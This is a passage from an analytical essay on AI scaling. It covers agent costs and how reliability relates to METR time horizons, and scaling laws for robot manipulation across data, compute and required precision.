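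Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord concluded that unsustainable growth in inference compute partly drove METR's trend. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. On tasks close to the longest they could handle, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Ord warned that the figures for o3 and GPT-5 were probably too high, because METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older, expensive model.

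Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) objects that an agent can cost more to run without becoming less cost-effective. Suppose an agent spends $6 on a task that would take an engineer one hour, and its successor spends $48 on a task that would take eight. The cost has risen eightfold, but it is still 5% of what the engineer would cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. Inference compute limits progress only if agents cost more and more relative to the people they replace.

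METR's published token counts mostly support this view. At market prices, successful attempts at tasks near a model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% as much as paying a human to do them, and that share has not trended upward from one leading model to the next. Even if we count only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as a human, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024.

The two analyses disagree so much partly because of how Ord calculated the hourly cost. An agent's estimated horizon depends on its results across the whole task set, including tasks much longer than the horizon. A budget large enough to reach the full horizon therefore has to cover those long tasks. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon makes the hourly cost look too high. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget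 of more than $10. The lower figures have their own bias, since agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them.

Costs could still rise steeply for tasks well beyond an agent's horizon, because failed attempts cost money too. In Stakenborg (2026), *Agent Economics*, the cost of each success grows exponentially with task length, while the human cost grows in proportion to it. Suppose each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, and the chance of success halves with each horizon added to the task's length. On a task five times as long as the horizon, the agent succeeds about once in 32 attempts, so one success costs nearly as much as hiring a person. If compute cost half as much, the agent would reach that price at about six horizons, only one more than before.

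METR's logistic curve falls more gently. With the steepness in the earlier example, an agent succeeds about 20% of the time on a task five times its horizon, and a success costs about 15% of the human price. Neither calculation includes the cost of checking which attempt worked. That cost is negligible when a program can check the result. But if a person needs a tenth of the task's normal working time to check each attempt, checking five attempts costs half as much as doing the task by hand.

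## Is reliability harder to gain than a first success?

The time horizons discussed so far are for tasks that an AI completes half the time. Anyone who hands over such a task has to check the result and, about half the time, have the work redone. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

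Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth. An agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day gets 500 wrong at 50% reliability, 100 at 90%, 10 at 99% and one at 99.9%. The last step adds less than a point to the average score but prevents nine errors a day.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple formula for how success depends on task length. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need, and any failure ruins the whole task. Then:

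success = 0.5^(t / T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon. The chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by T, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Solving the formula for t gives the longest task the agent can do with a required probability p:

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

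If T is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is T × 0.223 / 0.693, or about 0.32 of T. The 99% horizon is T × 0.01005 / 0.693, or about 1/69 of T. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could therefore do tasks of about 5 hours with 80% reliability, but only 14-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

Under Ord's formula, an agent attempting a fixed task needs a 3.3-fold increase in its 50% horizon to go from 10% to 50% success, a 6.6-fold increase to go from 50% to 90%, and about a tenfold increase for each nine after that. By this measure, reliability is harder to gain than a first success, but the second and third nines are about equally hard.

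A tenfold increase in the horizon is 3.3 doublings. That takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and one year if it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026. By the two estimates given earlier, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.6 to 4 times as long. With unchanged methods, each extra nine of reliability would therefore take roughly 50 to 250 times as much training compute.

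### Why measured horizons fall off faster

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. Given the 50% horizon, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes. METR (2026) then corrected a curve-fitting mistake and revised the figures to about 12 hours for 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. The 80% horizon was still less than a third of the length the formula predicts.

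Part of the shortfall comes from how METR fits its curve. The curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks. When an agent fails some of them, the fitted slope becomes gentler, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. To measure this effect, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better.

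Errors in the human task times also flatten the curve. A rough correction for them gives 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula would then predict about two and a half hours at 80%. That is nearly twice the corrected figure, compared with more than three times before the correction.

Equally long tasks also differ in difficulty, which would lower the 80% horizon even with perfect measurements. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate throughout each task, but its half-life is 6 hours on half of the tasks and 64 hours on the others. It succeeds on about 50% of 16-hour tasks overall. Its 80% horizon is under 4 hours, compared with about 5 if its half-life were 16 hours on every task, because it often fails the harder tasks even when they are short.

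Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that this variation makes true 80% horizons about ten times shorter than METR's. For one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss calculates about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. Commenters who work on METR's estimates replied that its curve already reflects the variation, since METR fits it to results on both hard and easy tasks. One of them, a statistician, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's from a similar model, and suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in guessed human times as real differences in difficulty. That seems plausible, but estimates of the 80% horizon still differ more than tenfold.

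Another explanation is that agents tend to fail early. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, equivalent to replacing t / T in Ord's formula with (t / T)^k. If k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k to be 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less overall, but k had no clear relation to model size. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably isn't constant.

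The choice of curve matters a lot at high reliability. The table shows the longest task an agent with a 16-hour horizon could do under each curve. The column for METR's curve uses the steepness from the earlier example.

| Required success | Constant failure rate | METR's kind of curve | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 14 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 16 min | 42 min |
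| 99% | 14 min | 5 min | 50 s |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 20 s | 1 s |

We can't tell from METR's data which of the last two columns is closer to the truth. Hamilton's curve was the better fit for seven models and METR's for another seven. When Ord compared the fitted curves, Hamilton's gave a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's.

### Do 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons?

In its original study, METR estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR still describes the two trends as very similar. Its figures for individual models since then look less alike. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5.

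| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

In the year between the first and last of these models, the 50% horizon grew 12-fold, doubling about every 3.3 months, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, doubling about every 5.4 months.

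The falling ratio may be mostly noise rather than evidence that reliability is falling behind, because it rests on noisy slopes that METR estimated separately for each model. METR also enlarged its task set before the Opus 4.6 estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicts held-out results better. With a single slope, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, about a fifth, so both grow at the same rate. At that ratio, models would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about 16 months after reaching 50% if horizons double every seven months, and about 8 months after at the faster November rate.

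The gap may be wider in real work. Naam's comparisons imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. If OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of nearly an hour. But some real assignments may be impossible for anyone to complete as written, which would lower the 80% horizon of even a dependable agent.

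METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes human completion times harder to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row, and showing 99.9% would take about 3,000. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate, because even a perfect agent would score only 99% if 1% of the tasks were impossible. METR expects the true trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but nobody has measured it.

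### What happens when an agent repeats a task?

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose both average 60% on a set of tasks, but the first always solves the same 60% of the tasks and the second has a 60% chance on every task. If each attempts every task four times, the first solves 60% of the tasks all four times and the second only 13%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the two cases by running each task repeatedly and sorting tasks into those the agent solves every time, sometimes or never. It measures reliability as the share solved every time.

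METR's repeated runs allow a similar comparison for software. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average across models, this length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, which requires only one success. If an agent's failure rate were constant, it would be four times shorter, because four runs of a task would be as risky as one run of a task four times as long. Agents are therefore more consistent than a constant rate implies, with more failures on tasks they can't do and fewer from random slips.

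Zhao used the same kind of comparison to test Hamilton's idea that the risk of failure falls during a task. A curve like METR's can't show whether this is true, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same shape. Zhao found no evidence of a falling risk in the repeated runs. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the risk rises, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. But the same pattern would appear if the difficulty of tasks for AI grew faster than the time people need to do them. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish between these explanations.

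Evidence on the consistency of newer models is less encouraging than METR's trend at 80%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Its measures include whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. A model that always fails a task has perfectly consistent outcomes, so it can become less consistent when it starts to succeed some of the time. Low consistency may therefore be temporary on tasks near the limit of what models can do, but it is more worrying on tasks they have been able to do for years.

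### Driverless cars

Driving is the best-known case of a long wait between an impressive demonstration and a dependable service. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer steered for 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, started charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, at first with safety drivers. In October 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip, it opened fully driverless rides there to the general public.

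Reports to California's regulator give a rough idea of the pace. Test drivers took over from Google's cars about once every 1,250 miles in 2015, and from Waymo's about once every 11,000 miles in 2018. This is a ninefold improvement in three years, or nearly one nine. (Companies had some discretion over which takeovers to report, and they chose where to drive.)

Waymo's researchers later compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. That was still too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths alone. American roads have about one death per 80 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that.

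We can't infer from the long delay how much compute each additional nine of reliability required, because Waymo also had to improve its sensors, map streets, collect experience of rare events and persuade regulators. Developers of software agents can work faster, since they can run thousands of attempts in an afternoon and discard the failures, whereas a car's collision can't be undone.

### Can more compute make agents reliable?

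Narayanan doubted that more compute alone would make agents reliable. In the *Asterisk* exchange, Cotra proposed testing this by building an agent that reliably shops or plans a wedding, even if triple-checking everything makes it too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this result would be very convincing, because cost barriers probably wouldn't last long.

The main reply to Narayanan is that developers can use inference compute to make an agent more reliable by letting it try again, provided that someone can check the results. If each attempt succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, at least one of seven succeeds 99.2% of the time, and at least one of ten 99.9% of the time. Each extra nine of reliability takes only about 3.3 more attempts, which requires far less compute than a 50-fold increase in training compute.

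Checking during the task takes even less compute. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon splits a 16-hour task into one-hour pieces, tests each piece and redoes it once if it fails. By Ord's formula, each piece has a 4.2% chance of failing. Retrying each failed piece once raises the chance of completing the whole task from 50% to 97% and adds about 4% to the compute, not counting the tests.

Voting can help when nobody can check an answer but a program can compare several. If each attempt is right 90% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right about 99% of the time. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time and the wrong attempts tend to give the same answer, adding votes makes the majority answer less likely to be right.

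All these calculations assume that attempts fail independently, which they often don't. GPT-5, for example, failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Even with a perfect check, retries would raise its success rate near its horizon only from about half to about two thirds, unless it could have solved some of the tasks it always failed with many more attempts.

An imperfect checker also limits reliability. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones, and the agent retries until the checker accepts a result. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct, 95% of the accepted results are correct, and allowing more attempts doesn't raise that figure. If each attempt has only a 10% chance, 69% of the accepted results are correct. Keeping the same reliability on tasks the agent finds harder therefore requires a more accurate checker.

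Narayanan's doubt is therefore weakest for code with thorough tests and strongest for the shopping agent, which may detect a mistake only after spending the money.

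## Does robot manipulation improve predictably with data and compute?

Robots can rarely undo a failed attempt, so they have to get most of their reliability from training. Until 2024, researchers had barely measured how robots' handling of objects improves with more training. Companies and laboratories have since measured this using up to a million hours of recordings. In most of these experiments, prediction errors fell smoothly as data and compute grew. Success on real robots usually rose too, but less predictably.

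### How robot foundation models learn

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on data from many robots and tasks. It is meant to control a robot on tasks the model was not built for. Most developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text, and add a part that produces movements. The model receives camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs a short sequence of movements, often by starting from random ones and refining them in a few steps. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, and the model then generates the next one from new images.

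The training is mainly imitation. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the movements the model predicts are closer to those a person made in the same situation. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes two stages. In the first, the model learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with hand-held grippers and cameras, without a robot. Another AI model had captioned each clip to describe how the scene changed. In the second, the model trained on about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots, to learn to move robot arms and follow ordinary instructions. Other developers add stages, as in *Mind to Hand* (2025), which begins with training on pictures and text about space and planning and ends with reinforcement learning.

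Some researchers instead train a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after a given movement. To control a robot, a program runs many sequences of movements through the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

Scaling laws for both kinds of model describe how prediction error or the share of tasks the robot completes changes with the hours of data, the variety of rooms and objects, the number of parameters, or the training compute. Many of these laws include only data, but training on a larger data set usually takes more steps, so compute often rises too.

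Two studies started this line of work. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) combined results from 327 papers and found that robot performance follows power laws in data, model size and compute, and that it improves notably faster than performance on language tasks as these increase. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The robots' performance with new objects in new places roughly followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects.

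### What did hundreds of thousands of hours buy?

In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained versions on different amounts of this data, then trained each further on 16 sets of tasks. More of the initial data lowered the error on all 16, following the law

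error = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of initial data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks.

Versions with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving during training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist AI notes that language models had stalled in the same way at around 10 million parameters, and suggests that physical skill may need more compute before it starts to improve. If so, manipulation would resemble Task B, the hypothetical task with a high threshold and a normal slope. But this compares parameter counts from different experiments, and it concerns the size at which a model stops learning from more data, not the compute a robot needs to succeed.

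In blind tests on real robots, models with more initial training succeeded more often after 5.6 hours of practice data for the tasks. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, took more than 550 hours of practice data. The company's next model, GEN-1, used over half a million hours of data, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The Robot Report also reports that GEN-1 can't do every task and that, according to the company, some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

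*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports figures that outsiders can analyze more closely. To save compute, Xiaomi ran its scaling tests on about 20,000 of its 100,000 hours of data. It then tested each version of the model on four household jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in places and with objects that were not in the training data.

| Hours of first-stage data | Success in new environments |
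|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

Part of the apparent slowdown in gains is the normal flattening of an S-curve near the top. Each doubling of the data added about 0.34 to the log-odds of success between 2,500 and 10,000 hours, and 0.30 between 10,000 and 20,000. (A logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds.) If these rates continued, reaching 90% success would take 10 to 13 times as much data, or 200,000 to 260,000 hours, and reaching 99% would take tens of millions of hours. The slope is about as shallow as that of the hypothetical Task C, though here it is per tenfold increase in data. These projections are long extrapolations from four tasks, and Xiaomi did not vary the second stage of training, which could also raise success.

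Larger models helped less consistently. With 20,000 hours of data, success rose from 61% to 75% when the model grew from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters, but only to 79% at 10.5 billion. Xiaomi concludes that data had become the main bottleneck.

Video of people at work, filmed from head height, is easier to collect than robot data. *EgoScale* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and *HumanScale* (2026) both fit this law to it:

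error = a − b × ln(hours of video)

NVIDIA reports that each doubling of the amount of video lowers the error by the same amount, with an almost perfect fit from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Its robots also completed more of their tasks as the amount of video increased. The law can't hold forever, because the error would eventually fall below zero. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) finds that success in simulation also rises logarithmically between 100 and 50,000 hours.

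The company Dyna Robotics used the most video, a million hours. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that, after further training on robot data, its model scored 20% on 14 tasks with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Dyna Robotics (2026) describes this kind of improvement as smooth and free of plateaus. But the last tenfold increase added only about half as many points as the one before, although an S-curve should be steepest near 50%. One task also improved abruptly. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. A forecaster who had only the first three results would have mistaken this task for Task D, which never improves.

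### How much compute does each skill take?

Most of these studies measure data, so they offer little evidence about compute. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta measured compute directly in *RoboJEPA* (2026). They trained world models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public data sets from 12 kinds of robot, using between 2×10^19 and 9.5×10^22 FLOP. A separate encoder model, which they left unchanged, turned each camera image into a grid of numbers, and the world model predicted how those numbers would change as the robot moved.

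The error over nine predicted steps followed the law

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

Here C is training compute and E is the error that more compute can't remove. If γ were zero, this would be an ordinary power law. When γ is positive, each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the remaining error above E than the last. Zholus and colleagues fitted four kinds of curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters and tested the curves on models with 4 and 8 billion. This one predicted the larger models' results best, with prediction errors less than half those of an ordinary power law.

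For recordings from real robots, the fitted constants are A = 7.96×10^−19, α = 1.91, γ = 0.02308 and E = 0.218. They give an error of about 0.288 at 10^20 FLOP, 0.256 at 10^21, 0.234 at 10^22 and 0.223 at 10^23. The last is very close to the minimum error, E. Zholus and colleagues attribute this to the data, which the models had trained on several times, and think further progress will probably need more varied recordings, not just larger models.

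They also tested what the models could do in simulated kitchens. Different skills appeared at different amounts of training compute:

| Skill | Compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a target | about 10^20 |
| Moving it while holding an object | about 3×10^20 |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10^21 to 10^22 |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10^22 |

Only models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP could do the pushing task, even though the test counted any movement of the object towards its target as a success. Most of the improvement in reaching around an obstacle came between about 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, after which performance levelled off. On this evidence, models need more compute to start interacting with objects than to move an arm, but they don't then improve unusually slowly as compute increases.

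The thresholds are tiny compared with the compute used to train language models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50,000 times 10^22. The robot figures exclude the compute used to train the encoder. If thresholds like these were the only obstacle, developers could have passed them years ago.

Whether performance scales predictably also depends on the encoder and the training method. Scaling was predictable with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder but not with its predecessor, V-JEPA 2. When models were trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions, smaller models often beat larger ones at reaching around the obstacle. Training them to predict ten steps ahead produced a clear trend with compute and also lowered the error that compute couldn't remove. So a flat or erratic curve for robots may result from the training method, as it can from a badly designed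 test for language models.

On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and put it in the right place in 27%. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rates were 60%, 30% and 21%. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, which larger models did less often.

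### What does a tighter fit cost?

The kitchen tasks allow large errors, but many jobs in assembly or repair don't. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many demonstrations a simulated robot arm needs as the required precision increases. In their main task, the arm puts a square peg into a square hole. They varied the clearance between peg and hole from 10 to 4 millimeters, trained models on different numbers of demonstrations, and tested each model in hundreds of trials.

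At a fixed clearance, the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations, N:

log(failure rate) = a × log(N) + b

The exponent a was −0.72 at 10 millimeters, −0.35 at 5 and −0.19 at 4. Halving the number of failures therefore takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimeters, about 7 times at 5 and 38 times at 4. A tighter fit makes the slope shallower, as for Task C, instead of only raising the threshold.

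A second law gives the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate:

log₂(N) = m / (P − c) + n

P is the clearance, and c is the finest clearance the system could ever reach, however many demonstrations it had. (Xu and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm, but their published constants agree with each other only in base 2.) For the peg, c is 2.35 millimeters, and for 90% success m is 28.62 and n is 7.42. At a clearance of 10 millimeters:

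log₂(N) = 28.62 / (10 − 2.35) + 7.42 = 11.16

N is then 2^11.16, or about 2,300 demonstrations. At 5 millimeters the denominator shrinks to 2.65, log₂(N) rises to 18.22, and N is about 305,000. Halving the clearance takes about 130 times as many demonstrations. For 50% success, it takes only about four times as many:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
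|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

Precision and reliability thus each increase the number of demonstrations the other requires. By this law, a robot that succeeds half the time at fitting a peg with 4 millimeters to spare would need nearly 4,000 times as many demonstrations to succeed 90% of the time.

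The largest numbers are extrapolations, since the training sets typically had 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. Xu and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of clearance and data, and chose the value of c that made the curves fit best. With only five clearances, the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The law did fit two other tasks, stacking narrow blocks and rolling a ball at a target. But for the ball, a regular pattern appeared only with a larger network, so more data hardly helped below a minimum model size.

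Their most useful finding may be that c is easy to change. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimeters, and changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27. The original demonstrations came from a program that made small corrections at the edge of the hole. A program that pushed the peg straight in gave the model clearer examples to copy, even though it succeeded only about half the time at 5 millimeters and its failures had to be thrown out. So when a robot approaches its limit, a better camera or clearer demonstrations can help more than collecting a hundred times as much data.

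We can't use the law to estimate how much compute robots need for precision, because each model trained for roughly the same number of steps regardless of how many demonstrations it had. Each model also learned only one task, and a foundation model already trained on thousands of other tasks might need far fewer demonstrations. Nobody has yet tested the law on such a model or on a real robot.

### How do the exponents compare with those of language models?

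RoboJEPA allows the closest comparison with language models because Zholus and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve, a plain power law with a minimum error. The language-model law quoted in the first section has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so if developers divide compute optimally between the two, the removable error falls with compute at an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

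| What the model predicts | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the removable error |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.154 | 90-fold |
| Scenes recorded with real robots | 0.151 | 100-fold |
| Scenes in simulated kitchens | 0.103 | 840-fold |

On the recordings from real robots, the slope is nearly the same as for text. This is weak evidence against the idea that the physical world is inherently harder to learn per unit of compute. The plain power law was not the best fit for the robot models, and its exponent depends on the estimated minimum error, which is 0.182 on this curve and 0.218 on the better-fitting one. On the better-fitting curve, the exponent rises from about 0.22 at 10^20 FLOP to about 0.43 at 10^22. The removable error falls faster than for text, but there is less of it.

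The error measures also differ. RoboJEPA's error is an average of absolute differences between grids of numbers, while a language model's is based on the probability it gives to the next token. Neither is a more natural measure of how wrong a model is, but the choice of measure can change the exponent. Multiplying every error by a constant leaves the exponent the same, while squaring the errors, as many robot studies do, doubles it.

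Even a loose comparison isn't possible for most of the other robot studies. Generalist AI's law concerns data instead of compute, and it has no minimum-error term, which generally makes the fitted exponent smaller. The logarithmic laws for human video have no exponent. The exponents for peg insertion describe how failures fall with the number of demonstrations, whereas Krajewski and colleagues' formula for language benchmarks relates success to training compute. Sartor and Thompson's conclusion that robots improve faster than language models has similar problems because it pools many tasks and measures of performance. It may also reflect the early state of the field in 2024, when small increases in data could still bring large gains.

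### Does a lower error make a robot succeed more often?

Most scaling laws use prediction error because researchers can measure it without a robot. This measure is useful only if models with lower error also succeed at more tasks. Among the large studies, NVIDIA, Generalist AI and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* report that models trained on more data had both lower errors and better results on real robots. Zholus and colleagues found a strong correlation between error and success in simulation.

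But action error, the difference between the model's movements and the demonstrator's, does not always match success, and Xu and colleagues decided not to use it for that reason. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared robot models built on vision-language models of 2 billion and 552 billion parameters. The two had similar action errors. Yet when a real two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it into a power strip, the smaller model succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and the larger in 9. (If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.) Both models failed only when inserting the plug.

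For example, suppose a task has 100 steps, but only two determine whether a plug goes in, and those two tolerate errors of up to 1.5 millimeters. Model A is off by 6 millimeters on the other 98 steps and by 1 millimeter on the two critical ones. Model B is off by 3 millimeters on the other steps and by 2 on the critical ones. Model B has about half the average error, but only Model A gets the plug in.

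World models have a similar problem. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, trained models to predict video of people handling things, and scored the hands and the objects separately by how well their predicted outlines overlapped the real ones. A model trained on 300 hours of video and given a drawing of the person's skeleton in each frame placed the hands as well as a model trained on about 15,000 hours without the drawings. Object predictions improved much less. The curve fitted to the object scores levels off at 63% of the highest possible score, compared with 86% for the hands, and the model trained on 30,000 hours had already reached 93% of the limit for objects.

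Increasing the model size fourfold had almost no effect on the hands and raised the limit for objects by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if each further fourfold increase gave the same gain, closing the remaining gap of 0.205 would take about six more, or roughly 4,000 times as many parameters. Dong and colleagues don't expect scaling to be a practical solution. Training the model to focus on moving objects raised the limit slightly.

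This result is the strongest evidence so far that one part of physical skill improves slowly with scale. Some of the gap may be impossible to close at any scale, because a single image doesn't show how heavy or slippery an object is, and the hand often hides the point of contact. A robot can get more information by touching the object and watching how it responds, so the result applies more to models that simulate a whole interaction from one picture than to robots that keep looking as they work.

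### New homes and new objects

Success in a familiar setting is a poor predictor of success elsewhere. Yu and colleagues' largest model averaged 96% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, but its success rate fell to 45% when they changed the objects or surroundings. Models built on smaller vision-language models fell further, from 91–94% to 23–31%. On the real charger task, moving the charger or the power strip from their training positions cut the largest model's success from 9 of 10 trials to 8 of 15, and the smallest model's from 4 of 10 to 5 of 15.

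A stronger vision-language model also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In one part of LIBERO, the largest model succeeded 88% of the time with 10 demonstrations of each task, slightly more often than the smallest did with 50. Compute used to train on text and images can therefore replace some robot data, which is the kind of transfer Cotra hoped for in the exchange with Narayanan.

But size alone may not explain the improvement. In another set of simulated kitchens, with 100 demonstrations per task, models with 2 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 43% and 46%, and only the 552-billion-parameter model did better, with 55%. That model has a different developer and design from the others, so its advantage could come from better training. A gap of about ten points between two model families isn't enough to estimate how much each tenfold increase in compute adds.

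The other way to prepare robots for new places is to collect more varied robot data. Xu and colleagues summarize the study by Lin and colleagues as finding that adding environments and objects matters far more than adding demonstrations in the same setting. Xiaomi's results are consistent with this. Its recordings came from homes, shops, offices and factories, and success in unfamiliar homes nearly tripled.

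New combinations of familiar skills are harder. On RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports 80% success on single skills in the training data, 57% on longer tasks in the training data, and 32% on longer tasks outside it. The best earlier model scored 15% on that last group.

General-purpose AI agents may offer a way around this. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra watch a few demonstrations, write down the steps as reusable skills and carry them out with existing tools for grasping and motion planning. Without further training, the system succeeded in 99.9% of standard LIBERO tasks and 92.4% of tasks under changed conditions. Those changes differ from the ones Yu and colleagues used, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Nie and colleagues propose that errors on new tasks will fall as a power law as the robot accumulates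 reusable experience, but they haven't measured the exponent. If they are right, robots could improve through inference compute and saved skills, which none of the scaling laws fitted so far include.

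## What keeps robots behind language models?

AI has proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, but as of February 2026 no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen. That month, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. Eleven tasks involve handling objects, and only one of them, picking goods in warehouses, had reached full commercial use. The lag could come from a shortage of compute, data, suitable hardware or effort. If developers can end the shortage by spending more, it has delayed robots but has not made physical skills harder to learn per unit of compute.

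### How far have robots got?

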